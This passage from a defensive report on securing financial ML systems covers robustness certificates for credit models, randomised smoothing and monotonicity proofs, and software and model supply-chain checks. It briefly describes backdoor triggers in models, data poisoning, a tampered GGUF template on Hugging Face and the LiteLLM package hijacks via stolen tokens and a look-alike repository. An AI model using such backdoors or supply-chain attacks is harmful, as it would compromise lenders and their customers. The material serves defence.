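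The researchers checked their results with an exact program that decides whether any permitted change would lead to approval. If the program proves that none would, it also certifies the refusal. They ran it on 35,009 rejected people and 384 models, each with 100 trees up to eight questions deep. Two of the four data sets concerned credit, and the others covered income and bail. The program took about 1 to 4 seconds per person, and only one case reached the 20-second time limit.

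The budget was a total shift of 10 or 20 percentile points across all fields. Moving from the median income to the 60th percentile, for example, uses 10 points. On the models trained for recourse, 79% of the people refused could reverse the decision with a change within the budget, so the refusals of the other 21% were robust to any such change. These models were designed to make refusals reversible, so the share might be very different for an ordinary credit model.

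For ordinary XGBoost and LightGBM models, a search found changes that would reverse between 9% and 73% of rejections, depending on the setting. No verifier could certify those rejections. On FICO's home-credit data, the figure was 9% for an XGBoost model with 72.8% accuracy and 91% for a recourse model with 71.9% accuracy. A lender that checks incomes may welcome the recourse model because applicants who really earn more can get a loan, but the same model makes lying easier if the lender checks nothing.

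These running times suggest that exact checks are already practical for medium-sized tree models, but the four data sets had only 13 to 23 columns, while the IEEE-CIS payments data have nearly 400. Baviskar argued in 2025 that certified methods often scale poorly to tables with many features and mixed rules, which limits their use in finance. Hossain and colleagues also have a faster method that handles models of up to 1,000 trees in a median of 7.8 milliseconds per person, but it can prove only that some change succeeds, not that none does.

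### Bounds for neural networks

A verifier for a neural network can start with the allowed range of each input and calculate the range of every later value, layer by layer. This is called bound propagation. Suppose a small network computes

u = max(0, income − 3)
v = max(0, 4 − income)
total = u + v − 0.5

For incomes between 3 and 4, u and v each lie between 0 and 1, so the verifier calculates that the total lies between −0.5 and 1.5. But u and v always add up to 1, so the total is always 0.5. As with the two trees, the verifier does not account for the fact that both values depend on the same income.

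More precise methods track such connections. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes, shapes that record how each value depends on the inputs. Zonotopes would give the correct total here, but they become less precise when the verifier can't determine whether a unit such as u is at zero or above it. An exact verifier can check both cases separately, but 30 undecided units can produce more than a billion combinations.

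Categorical inputs make the bounds even looser. If an applicant can switch loan purpose, simple ranges allow every purpose column to vary between 0 and 1, so they include loans with two purposes or none. The verifier can avoid this by checking each combination of options separately, but three fields with ten options each require 1,000 checks.

Linked fields cause a similar problem. In the earlier loan example, the instalment was 315.54 for an amount of 9,500 and 332.14 for 10,000. Separate ranges for the two fields would also allow a loan of 10,000 with an instalment of 315.54, which can't exist. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022), a study of image models, describes a solution that adds a layer in front of the network to compute the linked inputs. A lender could use such a layer to calculate the instalment from the amount. This is simple if the interest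 rate and term are fixed, because the instalment is then proportional to the amount.

Exact verification can be slow even on a small credit data set. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) tested networks built from logic gates, a design meant to make proofs easier. In the main test on German Credit, only one model could be verified within eight hours, and its layers had 150 gates each. Some larger models could be verified within that limit at certain other settings.

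### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify almost any type of model, because it only needs the model's answers. The bank adds random noise to a record many times, asks the model about each noisy copy and takes the majority decision. A small change to the record shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies get the majority decision, no change smaller than

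R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn it. R is a straight-line distance, and Φ⁻¹ converts the share p into a number of standard deviations.

With σ = 0.5, the toy lender would decline about 91.3% of the noisy copies of its refused applicant. Φ⁻¹(0.913) is about 1.36, so the certified distance R is 0.68. That equals the applicant's straight-line distance from the approval boundary, because the toy model is linear. For more complicated models, the certified distance is usually shorter than the actual distance to the boundary.

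The method typically needs 100,000 noisy copies of each record, according to *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022). Even then, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. It also covers only the smoothed model, so the bank would have to use majority votes for its real decisions.

Noise suits financial records poorly. It can give an applicant 1.3 late payments or an instalment that doesn't match the loan, so the model's votes are based on records unlike any in its training data. Bell-curve noise can't be added to categories. A bank could certify numbers and categories separately, but the two certificates wouldn't rule out an attack that changes both. Suppose z is 1.5, and an attacker can lower it by 1 by changing numbers and by another 1 by changing a category. Neither change alone takes z below 0, but both together lower it to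 −0.5.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a joint certificate for changes to numbers and categories. In a test on census data with a linear model, the method could certify over 30% of records when the numbers moved by 1.9 standard deviations and no categories changed. When two categories could change, it could certify no records once the numbers moved by more than 0.75 standard deviations.

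Horváth and colleagues avoid random sampling by using decision trees that each make only one split. This lets them calculate the vote share exactly, then subtract the worst effect of changing a given number of categories. The table shows their results on a public credit data set with seven categorical features. Each figure is the share of records that the model classifies correctly with a certificate, averaged over the two classes so that each counts equally.

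| Categories the attacker can change | Numbers fixed | Numbers change by up to 0.5 | Numbers change by up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1% | 67.3% | 57.1% |
| 1 | 52.7% | 41.7% | 37.1% |
| 2 | 29.3% | 23.8% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

A model that declined everyone would score 50% in every cell, because no change could alter its decisions. Compared with that baseline, the certified model is barely useful once an attacker can change one category. Leaving out the categories doesn't help, since a model that used only the numerical inputs scored 56.1% without any attack.

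### Proofs that a score moves in the right direction

A monotonicity proof covers every possible record. For late payments, it shows that

f(x) ≤ f(x′)

whenever x′ has more late payments than x and is otherwise identical, where f is the predicted risk. In the toy model, the proof is simply that the weight on late payments is positive.

Common boosting libraries can enforce such rules during training. XGBoost and LightGBM reject splits that would break a rule, and they limit leaf values. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured the resulting loss in ROC AUC on five public credit data sets with three libraries. The loss ranged from almost nothing to about 2.9%. It was typically below 0.2% on large data sets, and highest on small ones where the rules covered many features.

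Neural networks are harder to check. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that checking monotonicity in an arbitrary trained network of a common type is as hard in the worst case as certifying its robustness. Wurm considers it reasonable to use designs that are monotone by construction. The method in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) instead penalises violations during training and increases the penalty until the network passes an exact check.

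Monotonicity prevents some strange attacks, such as declaring a lower income to look safer. It does not stop applicants from overstating their income, and it even guarantees that a higher declared income never counts against them.

Monotonicity makes robustness certificates much easier to compute. If the model is monotone in every field that an applicant can change, the most favourable allowed record has each of those fields at its best limit. The lender can score that one record, and if the model declines it, it will decline every other allowed record too. This works for a boosted model with 1,000 trees as well as for the toy formula. It doesn't work for categories, which have no natural order, or for features whose effect is unclear, which Koklev left unconstrained. With a shared budget, the check is safe but too cautious, because the applicant can't push every field to its limit at once.

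### Changes that nobody specified

A certificate covers only the changes that someone thought to specify. The toy lender's proof covered falls in utilisation of up to 0.3. The refused applicant could still get approved as before, by paying off the card, which lowers utilisation by 0.6, and slightly overstating income. The proof is correct, but a fall of 0.6 is outside the range it covers.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, warns that incomplete or badly written rules can produce impossible records or exclude too many possible ones. For a certificate, excluding a possible change is worse because it gives the bank false confidence, whereas including impossible changes makes some decisions harder to certify. A bank that is unsure whether applicants can alter a field should therefore assume that they can.

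The changes a proof must cover are harder to list for fraud models, because each payment changes several aggregated features at once and a thief can split a theft into many payments. A proof about a single record with separate limits for each field would therefore miss much of what a thief can do. Published certification results for fraud models also seem scarce.

If a sound verifier certifies a record, no backdoor trigger within the allowed changes can reverse the decision on that record. The certificate doesn't cover triggers outside those changes. Wurm also proved that deciding whether a network has any trigger that works on every input is harder than certifying robustness, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. A bank therefore can't expect to find out whether such a trigger exists by running a manageable number of ordinary robustness checks.

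## Checking the origin and contents of software and models

A robustness certificate is a proof about one particular model, so it does not apply if the bank's servers later load a different model file. A bank that uses outside software and models has to answer four questions, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

| Question | Evidence | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the publisher released? | Hash and signature | The publisher, or someone using its accounts, released something harmful |
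| What is in it? | Component list | A listed component is flawed or malicious |
| Was it built from the source shown? | Build attestation | The source itself is harmful |
| Does it behave safely? | Formal proof | The harm lies outside the property proved |

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from an entire file. Changing one weight in the toy lender's model file from −0.5 to −0.6 would give a completely different hash. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. A matching hash therefore shows that two files are identical, but not who made them. If the bank copies the hash from the file's download page, an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too.

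If the publisher also signs the hash, the bank can check who released the file. Language models often come as dozens of files, so model-signing tools sign a list of hashes that covers the weights, settings and text templates together.

In the main GGUF campaign on Hugging Face, the attackers changed the template after publishing the model. A bank that had recorded the hash of the version it tested would have noticed the change. A signature would not have helped, because the attackers had published the model themselves and could have signed both versions.

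A signature helps when attackers can publish a package but can't sign it, as the two LiteLLM hijacks show. In March the attackers had a stolen publishing token. If LiteLLM had signed its packages with a key kept elsewhere, and users had refused unsigned packages, the malicious upload would have failed the check. In October the malicious release would have passed, because the attackers had taken over the right to sign. Neely (2026) explains in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that they pointed the official release system at a look-alike repository.

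### Component lists

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the packages in a program, with their versions and usually their suppliers and hashes. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also describe AI models, including the base model, training data and licences.

These lists are most useful after an attack. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that users downloaded the malicious October version about 49,000 times. The attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach about four and a half hours after uploading the package, and less than three hours after PyPI removed it. A bank with searchable component lists could have found its affected systems in minutes, including those where LiteLLM was an indirect dependency. It would still have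 needed a separate record of which keys each system held. The lists must also be current, because a build server that always takes the newest version can make a day-old list wrong.

A component list cannot reveal a backdoor in a model's weights. The list for a loan model with a hidden rule might correctly name the supplier, the training method and the loan data, all of which would look normal. But if researchers later found a backdoor in a popular open-weight model, a bank could use its component lists to find which of its assistants were built on that model.

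Both kinds of evidence are fairly new for models. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025, and Nvidia signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue. There are few public counts of models with a signature or a component list, so it is hard to say how far use has spread beyond early adopters such as Nvidia. Routine use in banks seems unlikely, because Carter and Ellison report that participants at the FINOS meeting in June 2026 were still calling for standard names and origin records for ordinary software patches.

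### Build attestations

A build attestation is a signed statement from the system that built a package from source code. It typically lists the package's hash, the source repository, the exact version of the code and the build instructions. Requiring an attestation would have blocked LiteLLM's March release, which skipped the official build system, but not the October release.

In October, comparing the source repository with the expected one might have exposed the look-alike, but only if the attestation recorded where the system fetched the code from. Some attestations record only the repository that holds the build instructions.

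A model's equivalent of source code is its training program and data. An outsider can sometimes check ordinary software by repeating the build and comparing hashes. This rarely works for a neural network, because its weights usually differ between training runs. A boosted tree model is easier to check, since training with the same data, software and random seed will often reproduce the same trees. Even a perfect match would not rule out poisoned data. An attestation could correctly identify a huge collection of web text as the training data even if nobody knew that 250 of its documents were malicious.

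### Pinning, mirrors and short-lived credentials

A bank chooses which versions it installs and where it gets them, but the publisher controls who can release a new version. The table shows how the main measures apply to three of the earlier cases.

| Measure | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Accidental flaw in an old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank pins an earlier version | Stops it | Stops it for PyPI packages, and for Docker images pinned by hash | Keeps the flaw in place |
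| Bank installs only from an internal mirror | Stops it if approval takes more than a few hours | The same, if the mirror also covers Docker images | Depends on how fast staff approve the fix |
| Publisher uses short-lived publishing credentials | Probably stops it | Does not stop it | No effect |

Docker images need a separate entry because a tag such as "latest" can point to a different image from one hour to the next. Pinning an image by its hash keeps its contents the same.

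With short-lived credentials, PyPI checks that a request comes from an approved build process, then issues a token that expires within minutes. If LiteLLM had used them, a token stolen from its build system in March would soon have been useless. The malicious scanner could still have used a fresh token if it had been running during a release, so it is also important to keep scans separate from releases, as LiteLLM began doing after March.

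The October attackers got in with the master key exposed in May, so they did not need a publishing token. Martin reports that LiteLLM noticed the mistake at the time and removed the file but did not revoke the key. The attackers probably could not have got in this way if the key had expired after one month.

### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

None of these checks shows that genuine software is free of flaws, but formal proofs can rule out certain flaws. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem published such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) contrasts the project with seL4, an operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

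The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for running such tests. Claude turned 239 of the tests into mathematical statements of this form:

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally

A program exits normally if it ends without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check programmers wrote into the code). Claude then wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified every step. The proofs total about 180 million lines, including roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

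The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers the functions that each test calls, not the whole library.
- It covers compiled programs for RISC-V, a type of processor that few bank servers use.
- Each program runs a single thread within a fixed amount of memory, and contains all its libraries in one file.
- It assumes that the mathematical models of the processor and of Linux are accurate, and that the hardware works.

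Some of the proofs also apply only to code that Claude had first repaired, so they do not cover a bank that runs a release without those repairs.

At least one library from the project, libexpat, matters to banks. It reads XML, the format of many payment messages, and Python includes a copy of it. OpenNET reports that Claude found a buffer overflow, a type of memory error, in it. Neither OpenNET nor EconoTimes names XGBoost, PyTorch or LiteLLM among the 123, so financial AI systems seem to benefit mainly through the general-purpose code beneath them. For now, the repairs may help banks more than the proofs, because a repaired library is safer on any processor. OpenNET reports several hundred bugs, all of which fuzzing had missed.

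The value of a proof also depends on which property it proves. A proof that software cannot crash would not have ruled out the Apache Struts flaw that exposed Equifax's data, because that flaw made the software treat part of a web request as a command without any memory error. The same proof could in principle hold for malicious code, such as a credential stealer that copies passwords and then exits normally.

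Other teams have proved more, but about smaller pieces of software. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the library behind the Signal messaging app, including authentication and the secrecy of past messages if a key later leaks. The proofs cover the unmodified code on Arm processors. They run to about 6.5 million lines but depend on about 26,000 lines of definitions and processor rules that people have to trust. If one of those definitions gets the meaning of "secret" wrong, the software can be insecure even though the proof is correct.

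Most servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that covers a whole x86 program running on Linux. That program contains all its libraries in one file, whereas a typical Python system loads libraries as it runs.

### Proving which model produced a score

Suppose a vendor shows a bank's validators one scoring model but answers live queries with a cheaper one. If the bank has the model file, it can rerun some applications and compare the scores. If the vendor keeps the model secret, a zero-knowledge proof could settle the matter:

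1. The vendor publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.
2. The vendor scores an application and creates a proof that the committed weights give that score for that record.
3. The bank checks the proof against the commitment, without seeing the weights.

For the toy lender, the proof would show that four hidden numbers turn an income of 3, utilisation of 0.6 and one late payment into a probability of 0.82. The proof reveals nothing more about the numbers, although a client could work them out from four precise scores. It does not show that the income is true or that the model is fair. If the vendor commits to a model with a backdoor, proofs of the backdoored decisions will also be valid.

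The time needed to produce a proof depends mainly on the size of the model. In 2020, Zhang, Fang and colleagues needed 250 seconds to prove the accuracy of a 1,029-node decision tree on 5,000 records, or about 0.05 seconds per record. A boosted model with hundreds of trees would take longer. In 2024, the zkLLM system took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. Newer methods and hardware have probably shortened these times. At the older speeds, proofs seem practical for loan decisions, where a delay of some seconds does no harm, but not for every reply in a customer chat.

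The software that creates and checks the proofs can also have flaws. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a critical flaw in a library for OpenVM, a system that produces proofs about ordinary programs. The library accepted a value from the prover without fully checking it, so a dishonest prover could make a false equation pass as true. The developers have fixed the flaw, which affected only programs that used that library.

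A bank that can see the model can store the hash of the model file with each decision and let an auditor rerun a sample of the decisions. This is simpler than using zero-knowledge proofs, which are worth the extra computation only when the party checking the score isn't allowed to see the model.

### What the rules require banks to know

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires them to keep a register of their technology contracts, but this register leaves out free packages such as LiteLLM.

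A supplementary EU regulation from 2024 partly fills this gap. Article 10 requires firms to track third-party libraries, including open-source ones, in services that support critical or important functions, and to monitor their versions and updates. Article 16 requires firms, where feasible, to analyse and test source code from open-source projects before using it in live systems. The regulation does not prescribe an SBOM, though tracking indirect dependencies without one would be difficult. It is less clear whether a file of downloaded weights counts as a library, but a bank could reasonably record it under DORA's broader duty to keep an inventory of its technology and information assets.

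From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to draw up an SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies of their products, but they don't have to publish it. If a vendor's product used the CrewAI agent framework, the SBOM would have to list CrewAI but might not include LiteLLM, which CrewAI relies on. Banks that want the full list of dependencies will have to ask for it in their contracts.

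Since March 2025, the payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, has required firms that handle card data to keep an inventory of custom software and the third-party components in it.

### Shared work through FINOS and FS-ISAC

Banks use much of the same open-source code, so they duplicate work when each one checks and repairs it alone. OSERA, the FINOS alliance that shares the cost of backported fixes, also provides open-source tools that compare a bank's software inventory with public registries and identify where a minor upgrade would be safe.

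Shared repairs make it harder to check where software came from. Suppose two suppliers each add the same security fix to LiteLLM 1.82.6. A scanner that reads only the version number would flag both copies as flawed, and neither copy would match PyPI's hash. Carter and Ellison therefore recommend standard names and origin records that automated systems can check. Without them, a bank could struggle to tell a legitimate repair from a tampered package.

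Another project, Akrites, works at an earlier stage. Its confidential team coordinates the discovery, repair and disclosure of flaws in critical open-source software, and dozens of organisations support the project with money or engineers. FINOS also maintains an AI Governance Framework, which helps banks add AI risks to their existing risk management instead of handling them separately.

FS-ISAC focuses on sharing threat information and on what each firm should know about its own systems. Its April advisory, *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, recommends a real-time inventory that includes dependencies and is good enough for same-day decisions. It also advises firms to stay within two major versions of the latest release and to work with suppliers to test fixes before a flaw becomes public.

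All of this is voluntary, and a bank can take part only if it has engineers. A small lender that buys its scoring model and software from a vendor will benefit mainly if the vendor installs the shared fixes.
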